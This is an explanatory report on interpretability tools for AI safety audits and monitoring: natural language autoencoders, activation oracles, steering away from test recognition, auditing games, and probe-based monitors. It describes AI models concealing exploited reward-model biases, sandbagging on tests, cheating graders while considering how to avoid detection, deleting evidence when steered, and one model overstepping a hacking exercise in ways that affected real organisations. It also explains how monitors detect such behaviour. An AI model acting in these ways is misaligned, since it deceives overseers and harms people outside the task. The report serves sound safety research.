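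The test was also easy in some ways. It covered only the next word, on prompts taken mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, and it left attention untouched. An agent hiding a mistake from its user may write thousands of words, and what it does at each point depends on the information attention carries forward from earlier points.

None of the behaviours that Shilov and colleagues describe is a plan or a goal. The group of neurons for "an" explains why the next word begins with a vowel, but not why the model wrote "essential" rather than "unhelpful". Suppose a model is about to hide a failed test from its user, and every active neuron has an accurate label, with one each for software tests, failure, the user and leaving things out. The same neurons might be active when the model is advising a programmer to leave a failed test out of a slide, or summarising a news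 story about a cover-up. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the neurons work together. Goodfire's best method for finding this out still fails to explain even a single layer on nine out of ten prompts.

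## Translating a model's internal states into text

Some researchers train a language model to describe a whole activation in English, rather than labelling neurons one by one. The most ambitious tool of this kind is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026. NLAs have helped to explain real problems in Claude models, but their descriptions also contain made-up claims, and nobody can yet reliably tell which claims to believe.

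### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the model under study on some text and record its activation, h, at one token and one layer, scaled to length 1.
2. Insert h into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a token. The verbalizer writes a description a few short paragraphs long.
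3. Give the description to the reconstructor, which never sees h, and have it output its own list of numbers, ĥ.
4. Adjust both models to reduce the reconstruction error.

Averaged over many activations and descriptions, the quantity to minimise is

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it chooses whole words, which training can't adjust slightly. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation. Each gets a reward based on −‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the activation and ĥ is its reconstruction, and training makes descriptions with higher rewards more likely. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs reached 0.6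 to 0.8.

The reward depends on the description only through ĥ, so the description doesn't have to be true or even readable. If both models came to use "purple teapot" for tax fraud, the reward would not fall. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this their central objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what it does.

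The text stays readable mostly because of the training done before reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.5 first read snippets of text and guessed what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each, and both halves of the NLA trained on these guesses. A penalty later discouraged the verbalizer from drifting too far from its original style. Some early runs that skipped the initial training produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

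The researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French to check for a private code. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the meaning of the text. This is evidence against a private code, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are true, because a false statement remains false when translated.

### What NLAs found in Claude Opus 4.6

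Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tested whether descriptions became more informative during training, using five tasks with known answers and three Claude models. Scores rose on all five tasks, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on every task, so the results show that training helps but not that NLAs outperform that baseline.

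The audit of Opus 4.6 before its release provides better evidence. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model replied in it, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. The NLA was not used to create that data, so the examples strongly corroborate its descriptions.

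In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how SAE features influence an output. In the graph, an "ends in 91" feature that was active before the tool ran outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone, though a less careful reader could have inferred such a plan from the word "deception".

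Researchers can also use NLAs to steer a model by editing the description of its activation. In one example, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended "had to grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description. They then turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

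A second edit is more convincing because it didn't name the new answer. The model's instructions contained a formula rewarding even numbers. The user asked for an odd number, but the model usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change to the activation. But the original behaviour was fragile and didn't seem to occur in the public version of the model.

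### Evaluation awareness that the model doesn't mention

NLAs have attracted most interest for detecting when a model recognises a test without mentioning it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which Claude could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to do so in one transcript and wrote nothing about a test, but the NLA's description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

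Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the model showed awareness of being tested in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, though it never voiced any suspicion in them. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any of the 50 descriptions of the model's internal states indicated a test.

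These percentages are useful only for comparison, because they depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each description had an independent 0.35% chance of indicating a test, 50 descriptions would flag 16% of transcripts and 500 would flag 83%. The measure can also miss obvious cases. On the blackmail test, the model openly voiced suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. The 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage, and even descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention the suspicion. So a low score is weak evidence that a model is unaware it is being tested.

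Nobody can observe what a model believes about its situation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect that belief. They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, and measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same on each. They also steered the model with a direction associated with being tested. Adding the direction raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered measured awareness.

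The rewriting result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the verbalizer could produce it by recovering only the topic of the text and guessing the rest. The verbalizer is a copy of Claude, so it associates stories about AI models and blackmail with safety tests, and it would mention tests less often after a realistic rewrite. The steering result is harder to explain this way. It shows that the verbalizer can detect a direction that researchers added to the activations, although the model's own representation of being tested may be fainter or take another form.

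### Investigating a deliberately misaligned model

The most demanding test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Anthropic had trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. The study supposedly found 52 biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and conceal this. An AI agent then investigated the model, and succeeded if it discovered that the odd behaviours were attempts to exploit known biases in reward models.

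Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data won 12–15% of the time, while agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is a real advantage on a task close to an auditor's job. SAEs revealed individual habits, for example through a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the motive behind them.

The result is also modest, since agents with NLAs still lost at least 85% of the time. When agents could search only the pretraining documents, they found the fake study almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. The result also depended on the layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one near the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer described specific biases but never the concept that connected them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model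 wouldn't know which layer to choose.

### Two other ways to get words out of activations

Activation oracles answer questions about an activation, and the Jacobian lens lists words associated with it. The three methods differ greatly in what they require:

| Method | Input | Preparation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLA | One activation | Guessed descriptions, then reinforcement learning; the latter took about 580 GPU-hours for a model with 27 billion weights | A free description |
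| Activation oracle | One or more activations and a question | About a million examples with known answers; 90 GPU-hours for a model with 70 billion weights | An answer |
| Jacobian lens | One activation | No second model; calculations on 1,000 prompts | A ranked list of tokens |

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer three kinds of question: what instructions a model had received, whether a text had some property, and which words came just before or after an activation. They tested these oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On three of four tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best other method, even when the comparison included methods that didn't use the model's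 internals.

Later tests were less encouraging. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, researchers in the MATS training programme collected neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from a model's reasoning about a problem and about a version that lacked information needed to solve it. The phrases were identical, but the model's internal state should have differed. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing. About half of its answers to another set of questions were vague. In one test, the oracle did detect that the researchers had steered the model slightly towards talking like a pirate before this was noticeable in the text. So oracles can read something from activations, but often seem to rely on the nearby words.

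A question also gives an oracle clues for guessing the answer. An NLA isn't asked a question, so its mention of Russian was better evidence than an oracle's "yes" to "Does the model think the user is Russian?" would have been. The order of options can also affect an oracle's answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks oracles whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, then swaps the two words in case the oracle favours the last one. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes more fundamental fixes, including better training conversations and activations from several layers.

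The Jacobian lens leaves less room for invention. It comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Anthropic researchers. The title refers to a theory in neuroscience on which a thought becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it. The lens measures how a tiny change to an activation at one layer would change the model's final layer, both at that token and at later ones. A table of such sensitivities is called a Jacobian. The researchers average it over positions and 1,000 prompts to get one table, J, for each layer. They then calculate

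scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here h is the activation, "norm" rescales its numbers, W is the table the model uses to convert its final list of numbers into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top tokens are those the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later, in an average context. The averaging is meant to separate ideas the model could put into words from what it is currently writing.

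When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In some safety tests it listed "fake" and "fictional". Removing those representations could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not, which suggests that they affected its behaviour.

The lens outputs only single tokens, which can't express many concepts, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. The output also lacks grammar, so a list containing "secretly" and "trick" doesn't show who is tricking whom. In October 2026, Anthropic published preliminary results for an improved version, the J++ lens. Very noisy sensitivities at some positions spoil the original lens's average, so the new version sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each and learns how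 much weight to give them. In practice, this mostly discards the bad clusters. The J++ lens was better at revealing intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but it is still a single table per layer and can't adapt to each prompt.

### How much of the text is invented

Researchers can check an NLA's claims about the text the model was reading. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6. The NLA was right in 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of its claims about named people or things, and 24% of its claims about details. The wrong claims were usually still on topic. For a text about Korean royal records, for example, the NLA named a real chronicle that the text didn't mention.

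Smaller models do worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support over 75% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions. Some of the unsupported claims may be true. For example, a description might correctly say that the model suspects a test, but this would count as unsupported if the text never mentioned one. The descriptions were still very informative. Given only a description, another language model could pick the text's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

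Zhang and Turner tested how much the descriptions depend on Claude's initial guesses. In one experiment, they ended every guess with a call for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning soon removed it, since a sentence that never changes carries no information about the activation. In another, they had Claude make false guesses from the start. Only 0.7% of the resulting NLA's claims were plausible, meaning true of the text, yet it explained 68% of the variation in activations, compared with 70% for a normal NLA. This confirms Šekrst and Geld's argument. The normal NLA's share of plausible claims was also low, falling from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

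Both NLAs in that experiment were for a small, dated model, and Zhang and Turner used a fifth of the usual data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for Claude. But in three open models, Lek and colleagues also saw unsupported claims become more common as reconstruction improved. More computing power may therefore make an NLA more informative but less truthful, which complicates Ho's argument that unsupervised methods will improve with scale.

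Part of the problem may be fixable. An NLA's reconstructor makes a single best guess at the activation, and a description that narrows the possibilities without moving their average doesn't improve that guess. For example, if an activation could point north, south, east or west, learning that it points north or south leaves the average at zero. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards descriptions for narrowing the range of possibilities. For one Gemma model, it reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61%, with little change in how informative the descriptions were.

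Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried rewarding true claims directly. When they did so throughout training, the verbalizer learned to be vague. Using the reward only in a short phase at the end worked better. However, their judge could check only claims about the text and its likely continuation, so claims about the model's inner state, which safety researchers most want to trust, did not affect the reward.

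### Telling a reading from a good guess

The simplest way to check whether an oracle's answers come from the activation it is given is to ask the same questions without one. When the MATS researchers asked an oracle about topics that the Chinese model Qwen censors, it sometimes revealed more without an activation than with one. The oracle was itself a version of Qwen, so its own weights already contained the facts. Without this check, its answers would have looked like information read from another model's activations.

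A good text-only baseline can be hard to beat. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B was better at identifying an essay writer's native language from NLA descriptions of its activations than from the essay itself. The descriptions contained knowledge that Qwen had but couldn't readily report. Yet Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the essay than Qwen did from either source. An auditor investigating a small model might therefore do better to ask a bigger one. Auditors can't do this when they are investigating the most capable model available, which is also when an NLA would be most valuable.

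NLAs have not yet shown that they can explain why a model does something. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected thousands of odd behaviours and changed the prompts to find their causes. In one case, Gemma misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 answers. After the researchers renamed two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict, from the original transcript, which changes would matter. Access to NLAs, oracles or SAEs did not improve its predictions. The NLA's text usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but stated the connection in only 0.6% of cases where one existed.

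Such tests are stricter than most audits, and an NLA can be useful for suggesting good hypotheses even if it can't prove them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and confirming anything important by another method. Recurrence is the weakest of these safeguards, because a verbalizer that tends to describe dramatic stories as tests will make the same mistake at every token.

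Researchers could get stronger evidence by holding the words fixed while changing the internal state, as in the test with missing information, or by editing a description and predicting how the behaviour will change. They could also train several NLAs from different initial guesses and discount any claim that appears in only one NLA's descriptions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) suggests the more radical remedy of training the model under study so that its activations are easier to decode. That might make readings more accurate, but developers would have to check that it didn't change how the model behaves.

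The computation required limits how often anyone can run these checks. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, and long transcripts are common in audits of AI agents.

### Whether this is still mechanistic interpretability

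Sharkey and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as starting with breaking a network into parts, which an NLA doesn't do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbalizer a black box. NLAs and oracles are better described as interpretability methods, but not mechanistic ones. The Jacobian lens is closer to the original idea of mechanistic interpretability because researchers can inspect the calculation behind each score, but it too shows which concepts are present without explaining how the model computed them.

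Researchers can examine a probe or a circuit itself when a result looks wrong. They give this up with an NLA, because it uses one poorly understood language model to read another. The verbalizer may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model's hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which mechanistic methods might detect even if the model could never describe it.

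## Examining a model before release

Auditors looking for hidden goals or unwanted behaviour can do much of the work by running tests and reading transcripts. When they also use the model's internals, they ideally go through four steps:

1. Choose a suspicion, for example that the model behaves well only when it recognises a test.
2. Find an internal trace of it, such as a direction that is active when the model seems to recognise a test.
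3. Intervene, usually by suppressing that direction.
4. Compare the model's behaviour with and without the intervention, and check what happens after suppressing an unrelated direction instead.

A model might detect that a scenario looks artificial and still behave as it would have otherwise, so the second step is not enough on its own.

### The suspicion about Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic completed all four steps in a 2025 study, and people have drawn opposite lessons from it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* recommends, based on the study, that white-box audits become a standard part of pre-release testing. Google DeepMind's team cites it as evidence that interpretability researchers should try simpler methods.

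The suspicion came partly from transcripts in which the model remarked, more and more often as training went on, that a scenario looked like a test. Anthropic had noticed that models rarely do harm after saying so. Discarding those transcripts and counting the misbehaviour in the rest doesn't solve the problem if a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. It also discards most of the data. On one set of 100 prompts, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test more than 80 times, leaving fewer than 20 transcripts. Even if it misbehaved in 14% of the remaining cases, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 20 transcripts.

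To look for an internal trace, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a model snapshot taken partway through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They used it to compare an early version with the final model and listed the features that had become more active. On honeypots, which tempt the model to do something wrong, and on other misalignment tests, several of the ten features that had grown most were related to fakery. One responded to false statements and made-up terms, and another to text that seemed to have been written by a machine. For the honeypots, the researchers measured the features on the prompts alone, so the model's own remarks about tests could not have activated them.

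The researchers also used a technique from Goodfire that exaggerates the differences between two versions of a model. For each possible next token, it computes

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

With α = 1, the gap between the versions doubles. The scores are logarithms, so if the new model's odds of choosing one word over another are three times the old model's, the amplified model's odds are nine times the old model's. The amplified model pointed out tests more often and earlier, including in a scenario that Sonnet 4.5 hadn't described as a test. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 already leaned towards calling that scenario a test. The technique needs only the probabilities a model assigns to each token, not its activations.

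When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Sonnet 4.5 directly, it was not especially good at spotting tests compared with earlier models. Anthropic's interpretation is that the model could probably recognise tests from early in post-training, but gave this more weight as training went on.

### Suppressing the recognition of tests

The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent this recognition. Ten were SAE features, including the four that had first caught their attention and one for living in a simulation or a dream. The other four each came from a pair of short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". For each pair, the researchers recorded the model's activation at the last token of each prompt and subtracted one from the other.

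They then steered the model away from one direction at a time, at every token, during the tests. Steering has no effect if it is too weak and produces gibberish if it is too strong, so they adjusted the strength by trial and error and discarded transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled.

| Test | Transcripts mentioning a test, before steering | Misaligned actions before steering | Highest rate after steering |
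|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less on the honeypots. Suppressing some of them also led to misaligned actions, mostly at rates of 1–5%.

In one transcript, the model played an assistant that had been passing a company's techniques to students. The assistant learned from emails that a compliance scan was coming and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused, without mentioning tests. When the researchers steered the model by suppressing the difference between its representations of "undergoing testing" and "having a conversation", it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. So recognising a test may have affected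 its normal answer even though it didn't mention one. But the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should, which is unusual for these transcripts, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may have impaired its reasoning.

If any strong intervention makes a model careless, a rise in misbehaviour is not evidence about how the model responds to tests. As a control, the researchers therefore suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones. The model mentioned tests somewhat less but took no misaligned actions.

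This evidence is good but has a gap. The random directions had the same length as the chosen SAE features, whereas the researchers scaled the prompt-pair directions separately and let their lengths vary. The control therefore rules out a mere side effect more firmly for the SAE features than for the prompt-pair directions, which made the study famous.

The sample was also small. Eight misaligned actions in 100 prompts are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%, and 8–9% was the highest result among 14 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, misbehaved on about 11% of the same prompts without steering. Anthropic stresses that Sonnet 4.5 stayed below this rate even at its worst, but the difference on the honeypots could easily be due to chance.

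### How much of the good behaviour depended on it

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents the episode as a simple failure of measurement, in which the tests measured whether the model recognised them and not whether it was aligned. Anthropic's own conclusion is milder, and its data supports it. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test every time in the research sabotage scenarios, so if recognition explained its good behaviour, suppressing recognition should have had the largest effect there. Suppressing it raised the sabotage rate to only a few per cent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. Steering did not remove recognition completely, so the true effect may be larger, but it is hard to believe that recognition accounts for the whole difference between the two models.

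An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering, and sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots when steered. Anthropic infers that later training improved the model in ways unrelated to recognising tests.

The researchers also tested whether the four features predicted which of 1,000 responses from the earlier version, generated without steering, would be misaligned. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misalignment only weakly, though better than chance. They explain a small part of why the model behaves well in some responses and badly in others.

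Under steering, the model misbehaved mostly by obeying harmful instructions or going along with a leading scenario, which does not show that it was plotting to fool the testers. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test may remind the model of its principles, much as people drive more carefully past a police car. The auditor still faces the same problem, because a model that needs the reminder will behave worse without it.

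A more mundane explanation is that the directions represented both test recognition and something like ethics, so subtracting them removed both. Anthropic can't rule this out, but neither the prompt pairs nor the texts that activate the features refer to good or bad behaviour. DeepMind's team considers this the central difficulty of such work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that it is hard to verify that a change in behaviour comes from lost test awareness rather than from a side effect of the intervention.

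### Why two short prompts were enough

A single pair of prompts had worked as well as any SAE feature, so Nanda said the ambitious work on reverse-engineering had been useless for the problem.

The likely reason is that Anthropic already knew which concept it wanted. Someone who knows the concept can write two prompts that differ mainly in that concept, and subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's cancels most of what they share. A sparse autoencoder must already have learned a suitable feature, and it may have split the concept across several, such as fiction, fakery and simulation, so that suppressing one leaves the rest in place. Two prompts also take only a minute to write, which helps in the last weeks before a release.

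But the SAE was more useful than Nanda's remark implies. It gave Anthropic half of its reason for suspecting a problem, because Anthropic found the growth in the fakery features through a search that was not aimed at test recognition. The SAE was also competitive at steering in a second experiment, in which another model, acting as an auditor, held long exchanges with Sonnet 4.5 in 50 scenarios. Two directions stood out for increasing several kinds of worrying behaviour: the fictional-versus-real prompt pair and the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content. With that feature suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 trained a classifier on users' data marked "do not use", while noting that this broke the rules.

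A more serious gap is that the study didn't compare steering with the simplest black-box alternative, which is to tell the model in the prompt that the situation is real. Prompting beat every kind of steering in AxBench. A model that suspects a test may not believe such a statement, which is a good argument for steering, but the comparison still needs to be run. Another alternative is to make the scenarios more realistic. DeepMind's team thinks this will become very difficult as models improve, and values steering because it has different weaknesses.

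### Blind tests with planted flaws

In the Sonnet 4.5 study, nobody knew the right answer. Researchers can measure auditors' skill more directly by planting a flaw in a model and testing whether auditors can find it without being told what it is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published such an "auditing game" in March 2025. They had trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting known flaws in reward models, the same kind of objective that AI agents later looked for with natural language autoencoders. Three of the four teams that investigated the model had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team failed to find it, having no training data and only being able to send the model prompts.

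The successful teams used sparse autoencoders among other methods, and people often cite the game as a victory for interpretability. But these teams had access to both the weights and the data, so we can't separate the effects of the two. The data may have mattered more, since it was enough by itself in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' later test. The game does show how little an outside auditor may achieve with prompts alone.

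The results were much worse when the flaw was sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during a test. A developer misled by this may release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), researchers from the AISI, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic gave a team of three or four auditors five models, two of which were sandbagging.

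To win, the auditors had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagging model and at 50% or less for each honest one, and give reasons that a referee found clear. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours for reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes trained to detect deception. They correctly identified one sandbagging model, missed another and accused all three honest models.

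The probes did better than the black-box methods and indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tests. But they also raised false alarms on honest models. The auditors found the probe readings hard to calibrate or explain, and relied too heavily on the transcripts instead. So the internal methods gave some information about sandbagging, but not enough to distinguish deliberate underperformance from ordinary weakness.

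In the second phase, the auditors could also train the models, and got two out of five right. They would have done as well by accusing all five of sandbagging. The game's most useful result was that training a model on a single correct answer to a test question brought out the full abilities of both sandbagging models. This training sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was a poor way to identify sandbagging, but a developer can use it to learn what a model can do without knowing whether the model was holding back. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as the short-term remedy, and it requires no interpretation of the model's internals.

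Sparse autoencoders and better probes looked promising after the game, but the researchers already knew the answers by then, which made the test much easier. The exercise also can't provide reliable error rates, because it involved only one team of auditors and ten models, counting a practice round.

### What later system cards report

Anthropic has continued to publish findings about its models' internals in system cards, the documents that accompany its releases. The findings for Opus 4.6 led researchers to faulty training data. The others mostly concern what is active inside a model when it breaks rules and whether it recognises that it is being tested.

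*Section 4a*, part of an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes internal signs of rule-breaking, concealment and manipulation during the model's transgressions, even when its written reasoning showed none. When the model cheated on a training task, Anthropic found NLA descriptions of it thinking about how to avoid detection. In the card for its successor, Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that when the model takes reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, it is aware that they are transgressive.

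This matters because a model that breaks a rule by mistake needs a different remedy from one that breaks it knowingly. But the auditors had already seen the behaviour, and the internals helped them interpret it. That interpretation needs some caution, since a feature for concealment might also be active when a model is deciding not to conceal anything.

Reports that models recognise tests without saying so have become routine. *Evaluation Awareness*, another part of the same summary, reports that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, cites the card for Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards. In training tasks where the grader was easy to game, about 24% of episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded. This affected how the model presented its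 work, but not the code itself.

The newest of these models are Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that they too are a single model with different safeguards. For the system card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the automated audits, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% isn't comparable with Mythos Preview's 29%, which counted any transcript in which the model considered that it might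 be in a test.

cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this recognition changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The complaint is fair. If 43% of the transcripts contain a choice that depended on recognising a test, a reader needs to know whether the model would otherwise have refused less, cheated more or merely phrased things differently. A judge's opinion that a reading is connected to a choice is also weaker evidence than an intervention. In terms of the four steps, this is a much-improved second step without the third and fourth, which Anthropic had carried out for Sonnet 4.5 a year earlier.

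An outsider got closer to an answer two days after the release without looking inside the model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the prompt of a honeypot in which the model tended to cheat. The line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line had almost no effect on Fable 5.1, whose cheating went from 57% to 53%.

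The experiment tested one line in one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. It also measures the effect of announcing a test, whereas steering tries to remove a suspicion that the model already has. Still, it estimates a change in behaviour and used far fewer resources than a white-box pipeline. Any future claim that internals are needed to measure the effect of test recognition should be backed by evidence that a white-box method does better than this experiment.

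Examples of these readings changing a release are harder to find. In its account of the Sonnet 4.5 study, Anthropic mentions no change to the model or its safeguards, and concludes that it needs more realistic tests. For Mythos Preview, it required a new 24-hour round of alignment tests before staff could use the model in agentic tools. Interpretability researchers took part, so their findings could in principle have blocked that use. The tests found no coherent misaligned goals, and they missed the most worrying behaviours, which emerged only later.

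### Planted flaws and natural ones

Sceptics object that auditing games make auditors look more capable than they are. Researchers usually plant a single flaw in a single step, and all the participants know there is something to find. In the NLA test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues even knew from earlier work which layer to read. Outside these games, a model may have no flaw to find, or its flaw may be spread across many habits.

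The objection holds for the hidden-objective game but not for every planted flaw. Taylor and colleagues think their models may have been harder to catch than ones that go wrong by accident. Training had instilled the sandbagging directly, so the models could do it without writing out a plan for monitors to read. Models that sandbag without being deliberately trained to might reveal it in their written reasoning, or might be harder to detect because they adapt to whatever the auditors try. Nobody has enough natural examples to know which is more common.

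When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour. The UK AISI then gave the model a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

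The failure occurred in 21% of runs, so anyone who had run the same exercise 20 times before release would almost certainly have seen it without interpretability. Reading activations couldn't have replaced the exercise. To catch the problem beforehand from other transcripts, the auditors would have needed to recognise a general willingness to overstep limits and predict where it would lead. The Mythos 5 card's remark about knowingly reckless actions comes close to recognising that willingness, but it isn't a prediction of where it would lead.

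The incident changed Anthropic's formal risk assessment. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" and attributes the change to recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests.

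## Watching a model's internal activity while it is in use

The audits of Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 missed misbehaviour that surfaced later. Monitoring is meant to catch such problems as they happen, and to catch users who try to do harm with a model. A developer could have a second language model read every conversation, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026) point out that this can double the cost of a service if the second model is about as capable as the first. Their team at Google DeepMind used probes instead, and Google now runs such probes in public versions of Gemini.

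### How a probe raises an alarm

Turning a probe into a monitor takes five steps:

1. People collect example conversations and label each one harmful or harmless.
2. They run the model on the examples and record its activation at one layer for every token. Call each of these lists of numbers x.
3. Training finds a list of weights, w, and an offset, b, that give harmful examples high scores and harmless ones low scores. The score of a token is w · x + b.
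4. When the model is in use, the monitor combines the token scores into one score for the whole text and compares it with a threshold.
5. If the score is above the threshold, the system blocks the answer or sends the conversation to a slower and more expensive check.

Tillman and Mossing (2025) call this kind of simple classifier the "baseline approach" in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. More elaborate probes use a small neural network instead of a single list of weights.

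Probes take little extra compute because the model has to compute its activations anyway. Llama-3.1-8B performs roughly eight billion multiplications for each token, while a linear probe on one of its layers adds 4,096, about two million times fewer. Only whoever runs the model gets this saving, and the developer has to train the probe again for every new model, because its activations are different.

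### One harmful request in a million tokens

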